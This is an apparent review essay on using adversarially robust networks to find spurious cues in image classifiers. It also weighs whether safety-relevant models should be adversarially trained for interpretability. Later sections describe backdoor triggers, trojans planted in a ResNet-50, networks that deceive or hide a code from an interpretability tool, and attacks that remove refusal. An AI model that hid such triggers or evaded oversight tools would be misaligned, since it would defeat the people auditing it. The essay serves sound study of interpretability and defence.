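Singla and colleagues examined the class "monastery", where a standard ResNet-50 misclassified 38.6% of the photographs in ImageNet's training set. The error rate was 63.5% among photographs for which the activation of one robust unit was below 0.14. These photographs accounted for 35% of the class's errors, which implies that they made up about 22% of the class and that the error rate on the rest was about 32%. The photographs that activated the unit most, together with heatmaps and altered copies, showed that it responds to greenery. The standard network therefore misclassifies monasteries more often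 when there are no plants around them, and Singla and colleagues suggest adding training photographs with more varied backgrounds.

This is only a correlation. Photographs without greenery may also be more likely to show interiors or unusual buildings, which could be harder to recognize for other reasons. Removing the plants from photographs that the network classifies correctly would be a more direct test.

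A person also has to decide whether a cue is spurious. The standard network's error rate on purses rose from 31% to 42% when a robust unit that responds to buckles was weakly active. A buckle is part of a purse, so the network seems to rely too much on a legitimate cue.

In a survey, crowd workers looked at 1,200 visualizations of units and on average found more than 800 fairly easy to describe. Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft then used Barlow on two groups of photographs each. All of them could describe the units for at least one group, and ten could for both. One noticed that the network was using hair to recognize seat belts. But the practitioners were studying the errors of the robust network, so their success doesn't show that the tool explains a standard network correctly.

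### Cues behind correct answers

Barlow needs errors to work with. If a classifier recognizes every drake because of the water around it, there are no errors to explain, and the dependence on water stays hidden. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, therefore ranked the robust network's units by how much they contribute to a class, whether or not the answer is right:

$$\mathrm{IV}_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

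Here r̄ⱼ(i) is the average activation of unit j over the images that the robust network assigns to class i, and w is the unit's weight in that class's score. A unit with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the score, so it ranks above a unit with an average of 0.1 and a weight of 3, which contributes 0.3.

They took the five highest-ranked units for each of 232 ImageNet classes. Five crowd workers looked at each unit's top images, heatmaps and altered copies, and said whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 units were spurious for their class, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious. The true number is probably higher, because spurious units were more common at ranks four and five, the lowest ranks they checked.

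The workers had judged each unit from only five images. To label more images, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of the class that activated the unit most, and asked other workers to compare the five with the highest activations to the five with the lowest. For 152 of the 160 spurious units, most workers said the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets. Singla and Feizi could therefore use the heatmaps as rough masks for 52,521 images, without anyone outlining the water or the duck by hand.

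They used these masks to test standard networks by adding noise to one region at a time:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

The mask m is close to 1 where the unit is active and close to 0 elsewhere, z is random noise, and σ sets its strength. A standard ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the drakes correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on at least one spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one core region. That comparison picks out the extremes, but even on average, across four standard networks, noise on the surroundings lowered accuracy about as much as noise on the object.

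Noise doesn't remove the water, though. It may make a smooth surface look like gravel, and the network could change its answer because of the gravel. Singla and Feizi chose noise because blacked-out regions are even less like the training images. They also found similar results when each region received about the same total amount of noise.

### Photographs with the cue but without the object

Real photographs avoid this problem. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to produce the class label when the object is absent. To find such features, they multiplied each unit's activation by its weight for a class, then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of units that vary most among the class's training images. The class score is the sum of the components' contributions and a constant:

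$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + c_k$$

For "hummingbird", one component corresponds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training photographs. Another 15% show part of a feeder.

The next step also needs a robust network, because a standard one would produce static. Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed its pixels to increase one component, staying within an L2 distance of 30 from the original. For the feeder component, this produced a picture of a feeder with no bird. If the network confidently labels such a picture "hummingbird", the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger the label.

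They made these pictures for 128 components per class and kept the ten that the robust network assigned to the class most confidently. A machine learning researcher went through all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second person checked the findings. This left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

To test the findings, Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million photographs for ones that strongly activated a component but didn't show the object. They found photographs of feeders that the robust network and three standard networks all labelled "hummingbird", even when bees, which are an ImageNet class, were sitting on the feeders. All four networks also labelled graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. These photographs show that the cues can mislead standard networks, but not how often this happens, because the researchers looked for photographs that fooled all four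 networks.

The single units in *Salient ImageNet* had not revealed the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues think this is because several of a class's top units often respond to nearly the same images, while principal components have to point in different directions. A later version of *Salient ImageNet* lists more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes, but it uses looser criteria, under which a cue doesn't have to trigger the label by itself.

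Neuhaus and colleagues also assembled a benchmark of 100 cues with 75 photographs each. A network's score is the probability that it gives the class a higher probability on a photograph of the class than on a photograph showing only the cue. A network that ignores the cues should score close to 1. They then tried a repair called SpuFix, which subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive. To apply it to other networks, they find the direction in each network's activations that best tracks the robust network's component across the training images.

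| Network | Accuracy | Score | Accuracy with SpuFix | Score with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used to find the cues | 57.4% | 0.630 | 56.8% | 0.763 |
| Robust ResNet-50 from *Salient ImageNet* | 57.9% | 0.651 | 57.2% | 0.764 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.851 | 81.2% | 0.860 |
| Standard ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 0.748 | 82.8% | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 84.8% | 0.803 | 84.8% | 0.819 |
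| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 87.0% | 0.913 |

A model can score highly and still have a serious problem. One ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 on "quill" but labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill as "quill". It was only slightly less confident about them than about real quills.

The robust network's components also helped choose the benchmark photographs, so its improvement with SpuFix could be partly circular. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected another 30 photographs of feeders, Venetian buildings and American flags without using any network. The robust network labelled 21 of them "hummingbird", "gondola" or "flagpole", and SpuFix reduced this to 7.

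### Do the cues belong to the network in use?

All three methods take cues from a robust network, although most people deploy a standard one. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their units may reflect what is in the photographs rather than what the inspected network represents. A robust unit for greenery can separate monastery images that are easy to classify from hard ones even if the standard network being inspected has no similar feature.

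The features of a robust network transfer only partly to standard networks. Barlow looked for a single robust unit that isolates a group of photographs whose error rate is at least 10 points above average and which contains at least 20% of all the errors. With photographs grouped by their correct label, it found such a unit for 97.7% of classes when explaining the robust network's errors, but for only 59.6% when explaining a standard network's. For false alarms, the figures were 78.7% and 21.1%. SpuFix also raised the robust network's score by 0.133, but the standard ResNet-50's by only 0.009. The standard network may rely less on these spurious cues, or the matching may capture only part of how it represents them.

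There is also evidence that adversarial training itself makes networks rely more on some spurious cues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, proved that this can happen in a linear model, because using more cues forces the attacker to spread the perturbation budget across them.

Suppose head shape has the value 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the ground has the value 1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the training images, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. A classifier that gives head shape a weight of 1 and ignores the ground gives every cow a score of 1, which an L2 attack of size 0.2 can lower to 0.8. A classifier that gives each cue a weight of 0.5 also gives every cow a score of 1, but the same attack can lower it only to 0.86. L2 adversarial training therefore favours the classifier that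 uses the ground. That classifier gives a cow on sand a score of 0 because the two cues cancel out.

An L∞ attacker can change both cues by 0.2 at once, so both classifiers' scores fall to 0.8 and using the ground brings no advantage. Using the ground does help if it is a stronger signal. If its values were 3 and −3, a classifier could use the ground alone with a weight of 1/3, and the L∞ attack would lower its score only to 0.93.

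Moayeri and colleagues tested this prediction on 20 robust ResNets, which covered two sizes, two norms and five budgets. Using ImageNet-9, which has nine broad classes, they compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Nine of the ten L2-trained networks lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than the standard networks did, but only five of the ten L∞-trained networks did. A standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while a ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%.

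Each network was given a new final layer trained on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset where most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. All ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L∞-trained ones lost more accuracy than the standard networks when the background didn't match the bird.

A test with noise on an extended version of *Salient ImageNet* gave more mixed results. L2 training made the networks less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings, but L∞ training did not. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that background cues are too weak to help against an L∞ attack when there are 1,000 classes and the photographs vary so much.

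Both robust networks also did much worse than the standard ResNet-50 on the benchmark of misleading cues, which seems to support this. Part of this gap may come from how the benchmark works. The photographs were ranked using one robust network's components, and robust networks are less confident about real hummingbirds, which lowers their scores even if they don't rely more on feeders. But the robust network from *Salient ImageNet* wasn't used to choose the photographs and did almost as badly, so the selection probably isn't the whole explanation.

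An engineer who gets a list of cues from a robust network should therefore expect some false alarms. The engineer can catch these fairly easily by showing the deployed network a few dozen photographs that contain the cue but not the object. Missing cues are a bigger problem. If a hospital's scanner leaves a faint pattern on every X-ray, a standard network may use it to guess the diagnosis. Adversarial training would make that pattern unreliable, so the robust network may have no unit for it, and the engineer would not learn about it from the list.

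### Reading the network's own final layer

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) uses the inspected network's own units rather than features borrowed from another network. It replaces only the final layer, using a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, so each ImageNet class depends on about 20 to 30 units instead of 2,048. This lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2% and a robust one's from 61.2% to 60.0%.

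Wong and colleagues then kept only the ten units with the largest weights for each class. The standard network with the sparse layer still reached 69.8% accuracy, but the robust one fell to 45.8%. A short list of units accounts for less of the robust network's performance, even though each unit is easier to visualize. They had to add regularizers to get usable pictures of the standard network's units.

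In a test of whether the sparse layer helps people, crowd workers saw five units that a network used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and predicted which of three photographs the network would consider most likely to belong to that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, while random guessing would give 33%. The workers saw five units in both cases, so the gain didn't come from having less to look at. Five units probably reveal more about the sparse layer because it uses so few in total.

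Wong and colleagues also looked for spurious cues by showing workers images from two classes that activated the same unit and asking what the images had in common. The workers identified chain-link fences as a cue for "ballplayer" and water as a cue for "snorkel". Editing a fence or water into other photographs changed the sparse network's prediction to those classes.

Wong and colleagues applied the method to standard networks, which weakens Singla and Feizi's objection that it can't explain those networks' failures. Their stronger objection is that the workers saw whole images without heatmaps. Two images can share several things, so the workers may name one that the unit ignores.

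The network with the sparse layer also differs slightly from the one in use, so its cues have to be checked on the original. The edited photographs changed the original network's answer only in some cases. In a similar test on a language model that detects toxic comments, adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments made the version with the sparse layer classify them as non-toxic 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the original.

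### Borrowed saliency maps and counterfactual images

Robust networks can also help explain single predictions of a standard one. Zeng, Kowsar and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Deep Networks Explanations with Robust Attribution Alignment*, first train a robust copy of a ResNet-18 and compute its SmoothGrad maps. They then attach a small explainer network to the last convolutional layer of the ordinary ResNet-18 and train it to reproduce those maps:

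$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\lVert E(h) - g(f',x)\rVert_2$$

L is the usual classification loss, E(h) is the explainer's map, and g(f′, x) is the robust copy's map. After training, the explainer produces a map in a single pass without the robust copy. On CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet, Zeng and colleagues found these maps more faithful than those of ordinary attribution methods.

The main test is remove-and-retrain, which can give a map a high score for marking the object even when the ordinary ResNet-18 relies on something else. The explainer's training target comes entirely from the robust copy, so if the robust copy relies on the duck and the ordinary network relies on the water, the explainer learns to highlight the duck. This makes the method a poor choice for finding spurious cues.

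A counterfactual image explains a prediction by showing what would have to change for the network to give a different answer. The difficulty is that an adversarial example also fits this description. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use a robust network to tell visible changes from hidden ones. They represent a path from the original image to one of the target class as a series of codes z₀ to z_T, which an image generator g turns into pictures. The path's cost is

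$$E = \frac12\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_{k}\frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\big\lVert h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i))\big\rVert_2^2$$

where h_k is the activation of the robust network's layer k, w_k adjusts for the size of the layer, and δt is 1/T. The search first keeps both ends fixed and smooths the path between them. It then lets the far end move, and adds the standard network's loss for the target class. At regular intervals, it moves the end of the path to the point nearest the original that the standard network already assigns to the target class. On three image datasets, Zaher and colleagues got better counterfactuals this way than with earlier methods that also search a generator's codes.

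This method uses the standard network to determine when the answer has changed, so it is tied more closely to the network in use than the borrowed saliency maps are. But the generator and the robust network limit which changes can be made to the image. If a standard skin cancer classifier relies on a faint pattern left by one clinic's camera, the method may still produce an image that the classifier labels as melanoma. A doctor would see a darker, more irregular mole and could wrongly conclude that the classifier had responded to its colour and shape.

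## Should safety-relevant models be adversarially trained so that they are easier to interpret?

An engineer who uses a robust network to explain a standard one must check whether the two rely on the same cues. Deploying the robust network itself would make that check unnecessary. Some AI safety researchers have suggested a similar approach for models whose failures could do serious harm. They would train these models to be easier to inspect, instead of building tools to interpret ordinarily trained ones.

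*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) divides interpretability methods into intrinsic ones, which train a network to be easier to study, and post hoc ones, which interpret a network after training. It counts adversarial training as intrinsic, mainly because Engstrom and colleagues got recognizable feature visualizations from robust networks. It argues that almost any intrinsic method could be combined with almost any post hoc one, but researchers mostly study methods one at a time.

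Stephen Casper, who co-wrote that survey, wondered in an interview on the podcast AXRP how much easier it would be to interpret a network trained adversarially and with several other intrinsic methods at once, such as sparse connections and a modular architecture. He thought the AI safety community was neglecting this kind of work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (Bereska, 2024) proposed reverse-engineering robust models and designing training methods that use robustness to improve interpretability.

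The idea was still largely untested in 2026. Elimadi describes the GPT-2 study as a first step towards finding out whether robustness can make models easier to audit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, notes that detailed circuit analysis can take more computation than is practical for the largest models. It concludes that such analysis is unlikely to be enough for safety on its own and should be combined with oversight and measures taken during training.

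### The argument and its premises

Casper and Räuker and colleagues don't set out a formal argument, but their reasons fit together like this:

1. A model may have flaws that no available test data will trigger, so people need to be able to look for them inside the model.
2. A standard model relies partly on features that help it predict but make no sense to people, so people may never fully understand it, however good their tools are.
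3. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on such features, and interpretability tools then give clearer or more accurate results.
4. Those results help people find flaws that they would otherwise miss.
5. This benefit is worth the lost accuracy and the extra computation.

If all five are true, developers should train safety-relevant models adversarially.

Casper supports the first premise with an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen because it is extremely hard to factor. Testers can't produce that input, but someone who looks inside the model might find the part that checks for it. Inspection could also fail. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, mentioned a result that someone can hide a backdoor in a two-layer network so that finding it is as hard as solving a difficult graph problem,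 even with full access to the weights. Filan took this as a reason to give networks a structure that people can inspect.

That is a good argument for intrinsic methods in general, but a weaker one for adversarial training. The attack used in training makes only small changes to ordinary inputs, and no small change to a photograph of a dog would add the factors of RSA-2048, so adversarial training would leave the trigger in place. It could help only indirectly, by making the circuit behind the trigger easier to recognize.

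The best evidence for the second premise is the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network learned to classify real photographs from faint patterns that people can't see. Casper called such features "kind of the enemy of interpretability". Filan replied that a pattern in mathematics can also look random until someone finds a proof that explains it. Casper agreed that an explanation might use other building blocks, such as the adversarial changes themselves, but expected this to require a lot of automation.

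Filan's reply seems right, because a feature that nobody can see, such as a scanner's faint pattern on an X-ray, may still be easy to describe. The premise therefore holds for explanations people get by looking at pictures, but is less certain for understanding in general. It also comes from image classifiers, and text has no exact counterpart to a pixel change too small to see.

The third premise is true of only some tools. Gradient-based maps and feature visualizations work better on robust networks, but photographs that activate a unit don't help people understand a robust network any more than a standard one. Robust networks may also seem simpler partly because they have lost knowledge, since Elimadi found that robust toy networks dropped exactly the faint features.

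The fourth premise has the least support. Casper himself has noted that Engstrom and colleagues did not apply their results to an engineering task. The practitioners who later used Barlow could describe a robust network's units, but nobody gave them a standard network's units for comparison. Räuker and colleagues warn against treating such descriptions as findings. Someone who sees a dog's ear in a visualization has a hypothesis about the unit, which becomes useful only when it leads to a correct prediction or a successful repair.

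### Accuracy and milder training

Adversarial training lowers the reference ResNet-50's accuracy by 18 points, and using seven attack steps makes training take about eight times as much compute. Räuker and colleagues worry about such drawbacks because developers may abandon a safer practice if competitors do better without it. In some uses, the lost accuracy is itself a safety problem. For example, a skin cancer classifier might miss more melanomas, and making its mistakes easier to explain would hardly justify that.

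Filan worried more broadly that deep networks perform well because training can produce whatever structure works best, and that any constraint added to help people understand them will hurt performance. This objection applies less to adversarial training than to a hand-designed architecture, because adversarial training changes only the training inputs. Casper still expects some loss of performance. He said that too much regularization can very easily ruin a network, so the task is to find the right amount between too little and too much.

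There are signs that adversarial training can make networks easier to interpret without much loss of accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained at an L2 budget of 0.05 loses only 0.2 points of accuracy, although it's unclear how much its explanations improve. One of the AdvProp networks was slightly more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 and still got about half of the robust model's improvement in the Pointing Game.

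The GPT-2 study gives a more direct comparison, because Elimadi trained robust copies at several strengths. The attack size in the table is a percentage of the average length of a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word. The weight is the share of the training loss that comes from attacked text. The score measures how well a model completes a range of years. The edges are the connections needed to reproduce the model's choice between two names. The table includes only robust copies that passed a check for gradient masking.

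| Attack size | Weight | Score on years | Edges for 90% faithfulness | Edges for 95% faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.671 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.559 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.554 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.5% | 0.5 | 0.500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.442 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Training against an attack half as strong as the strongest one recovers about half of the lost score, and the circuits stay just as small on this coarse scale. Even so, the copy trained against the 5% attack scores a sixth lower than the standard copy. Stronger training generally continued to make the activations easier for sparse autoencoders to reconstruct, so the best strength depends on which tool an auditor plans to use.

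### The choice of attack

Developers also have to choose which kind of perturbation to train the network against, and the choice affects what interpretability tools later show. L∞ training makes gradients sparse, while L2 training makes them smoother. In tests by Moayeri and colleagues, L2 training also made networks rely more on backgrounds, so a developer who chose it to expose a classifier's dependence on backgrounds could increase that dependence.

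Training against every kind of attack at once is difficult. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites evidence that making a model more robust to one type of change, such as small pixel changes, can make it less robust to another, such as rotations. Gong and colleagues showed that developers can design the attack to produce a particular kind of map. This helps when developers know what a good map should look like, but they rarely know that when searching for an unknown flaw.

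### Robustness wanted for its own sake

The drawbacks of adversarial training matter less if a developer has other reasons to make the model robust. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives such a reason for models that help to train or check other models. For instance, a reward model scores a language model's answers during training. If it gives high scores to some kinds of gibberish, training will push the language model towards gibberish. Highly skilled models can be vulnerable too. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

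So for a reward model or a monitor, adversarial training could also make interpretation easier without extra work. The case for adversarially training the model that does the main work is weaker. FAR.AI's researchers are less concerned about weaknesses in that model, provided it has the right aims, than about weaknesses in an overseer, because a weak overseer can spoil the training of every model it oversees.

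But the robustness an overseer needs differs somewhat from the kind tested in the interpretability studies. Most of those studies used small changes to pixel values, while gibberish text and strange Go strategies are large, visible departures from normal inputs. A network trained to withstand such inputs might not have clearer gradients. Developers also can't count on getting this robustness soon. In 2023, FAR.AI's researchers put the chance of solving the problem before AI transforms the world at only 20%.

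### Inspecting one model and deploying another

A developer who can't accept the lower accuracy might keep a robust copy for inspection and deploy the standard model. Singla and colleagues used a robust network this way in Barlow, but such a copy can miss cues that only the standard model uses.

Another option is to use the robust network only as an aid while testing the standard one. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, look for a patch that makes a classifier give a chosen wrong answer wherever someone pastes it. They don't adjust the patch's pixels directly, because that tends to produce unreadable patterns. They adjust the internal activations of an image generator, which then draws the patch:

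$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

Here δ is the change to the generator's activations, and A applies a random transformation t to the resulting patch and pastes it into a photograph x at a random place l. C is the classifier under test. The last term favours smooth patches. It can also favour patches that look realistic and don't resemble the target class, and the researchers used adversarially trained classifiers to help judge this.

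In one case, the patches that made a standard ResNet-50 mistake bees for flies contained coloured circles. The researchers guessed that other coloured circles would work too, and pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network's answer changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence. This is the kind of tested prediction that Räuker and colleagues ask for, and it was made about a standard network. It weakens the second premise a little, since it shows that a standard network can have flaws that people understand once a good search finds them.

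### Finding planted trojans

To compare robust and standard networks fairly, researchers need flaws they already know about. A trojan is a flaw that someone plants in a network on purpose, so that a particular trigger causes a particular wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve in a ResNet-50 by training it for two more passes through ImageNet with a few altered or relabelled images. For a patch or style trojan, they altered one image in 3,000. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 points. They used three types of trigger:

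| Type | Example of a trigger | Wrong answer | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Style | Any image redrawn in the style of elephant skin | Ice cream | 100% |
| Natural feature | A fork that happens to be in the photograph | Cicada | 30.8% |

They then used nine methods to synthesize images that might reveal each trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Overall, no method helped people find the trigger more than half the time, and none worked for the style trojans. Patches drawn by an image generator were among the most helpful. Feature visualizations built from waves of different frequencies did not convincingly help, and visualizing internal units helped less than visualizing the output for the wrong class.

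The test for saliency maps was easier because the researchers used images that already contained the trigger. They compared 16 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, measuring how well each map matched the area covered by the patch. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector, and only occlusion beat it consistently.

Casper and colleagues ran these tests on ordinary networks, so the results can't show whether adversarial training would have helped. To find out, researchers could extend the benchmark by planting the same trojans in a standard and a robust ResNet-50, continuing the robust network's adversarial training as they do so, and showing people the resulting images in the same way.

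The robust network should still be able to learn the patch trojans. A patch of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 colour values, and changing each by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 is an L2 change of about 33, eleven times the usual limit of 3 used in adversarial training. For a fair comparison, the trojans would need to work equally often in both networks, because people may find a strongly learned trigger more easily. With 100 people per survey, the two networks would have to differ by about 14 percentage points on a single trojan for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. Averaging over all twelve trojans would make smaller differences detectable.

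Feature visualization would probably improve the most in such a test, because it did poorly on the standard network and depends heavily on clean gradients. Saliency maps might improve less, because a robust network's gradients tend to follow edges, and most methods already struggled to beat the edge detector baseline.

Success at finding trojans would still leave some doubt about whether the tools can find flaws that arise naturally. Casper and colleagues note that networks usually learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than natural mistakes. All their triggers were also visible. If a trigger were faint enough to fall within the perturbation limit used in adversarial training, the training might remove the trojan altogether, making the network safer but no easier to interpret.

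### Attacking the activations

A trigger like the factors of RSA-2048 is out of reach for an attack on the input, but an attack on the network's internal activations might get around this. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed the following procedure:

1. The network processes an ordinary input and produces its internal activations and an output.
2. An adversary searches for a change to the activations that makes the output as bad as possible.
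3. Training updates the network so that it behaves well despite the change.

If some neuron switches on when the factors appear, the adversary can switch it on without finding the factors. But the adversary needs strict limits, because a large enough change near the output could force the network to produce any word. Jermyn suggests keeping it away from the last few layers, limiting the size of its changes, and letting it alter only a small share of the activations, perhaps 10% of a layer. The method also has to start early, since a network that has already learned to deceive may have hidden the neuron too well for the adversary to find.

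A reader of Jermyn's post asked whether this training might push a network to scramble its internal workings, which would make it harder to interpret. Casper replied that this was unlikely in general, because a network would need to know about its own activations and be able to manipulate them. This reply addresses deliberate hiding, but ordinary training might still favour a scrambled arrangement because it is harder for the adversary to exploit.

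The evidence from language models is limited but points the other way. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas and Petrova, 2025) examines how Llama 2 7B represents its decision to refuse a request. In language models, this representation lies mostly along a single direction in the activations. Latent adversarial training concentrated it more than ordinary safety training or training with attacks on the word embeddings did. A concentrated representation might be easier for both auditors and attackers to find. Latent adversarial training made the model more resistant to attempts to remove refusal using a direction taken from another model, but less resistant when the direction came from the model itself. The GPT-2 study attacked the embeddings and found smaller circuits at high faithfulness, which is also evidence against scrambling.

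### Training for interpretability directly

Developers who want a network that people can understand could train for that directly, without adversarial attacks. Weight-sparse transformers (2025), for example, are trained with most connections kept at zero, so each neuron interacts with few others. This should make circuits easier to trace, but it doesn't guarantee that people can understand the parts. Räuker and colleagues cite one study in which pruned networks scored no better on concept dissection, and another that found no evidence of more interpretable neurons with sparse attention. Training for stable saliency maps, which still requires attacks, has had some success on images. When Boopathy and colleagues visualized a neuron in networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, they got recognizable textures much like those from an adversarially trained network, while a standard network gave nothing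 similar. Casper suspects that adversarial training may give more interpretability than pruning for the same loss in performance, but he offered this as a possibility to test.

Training a model directly to satisfy an interpretability tool also carries a risk that adversarial training largely avoids. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a network that learns representations that look human-like to the tool, while a hidden code that the tool misses determines most of the output. Training could produce this without any intent by the network, because it rewards whatever satisfies the tool. In ordinary adversarial training, the loss doesn't depend on the tool, so the tool can serve as an independent check. It becomes less independent if developers train many robust networks and keep the one whose explanations look best.
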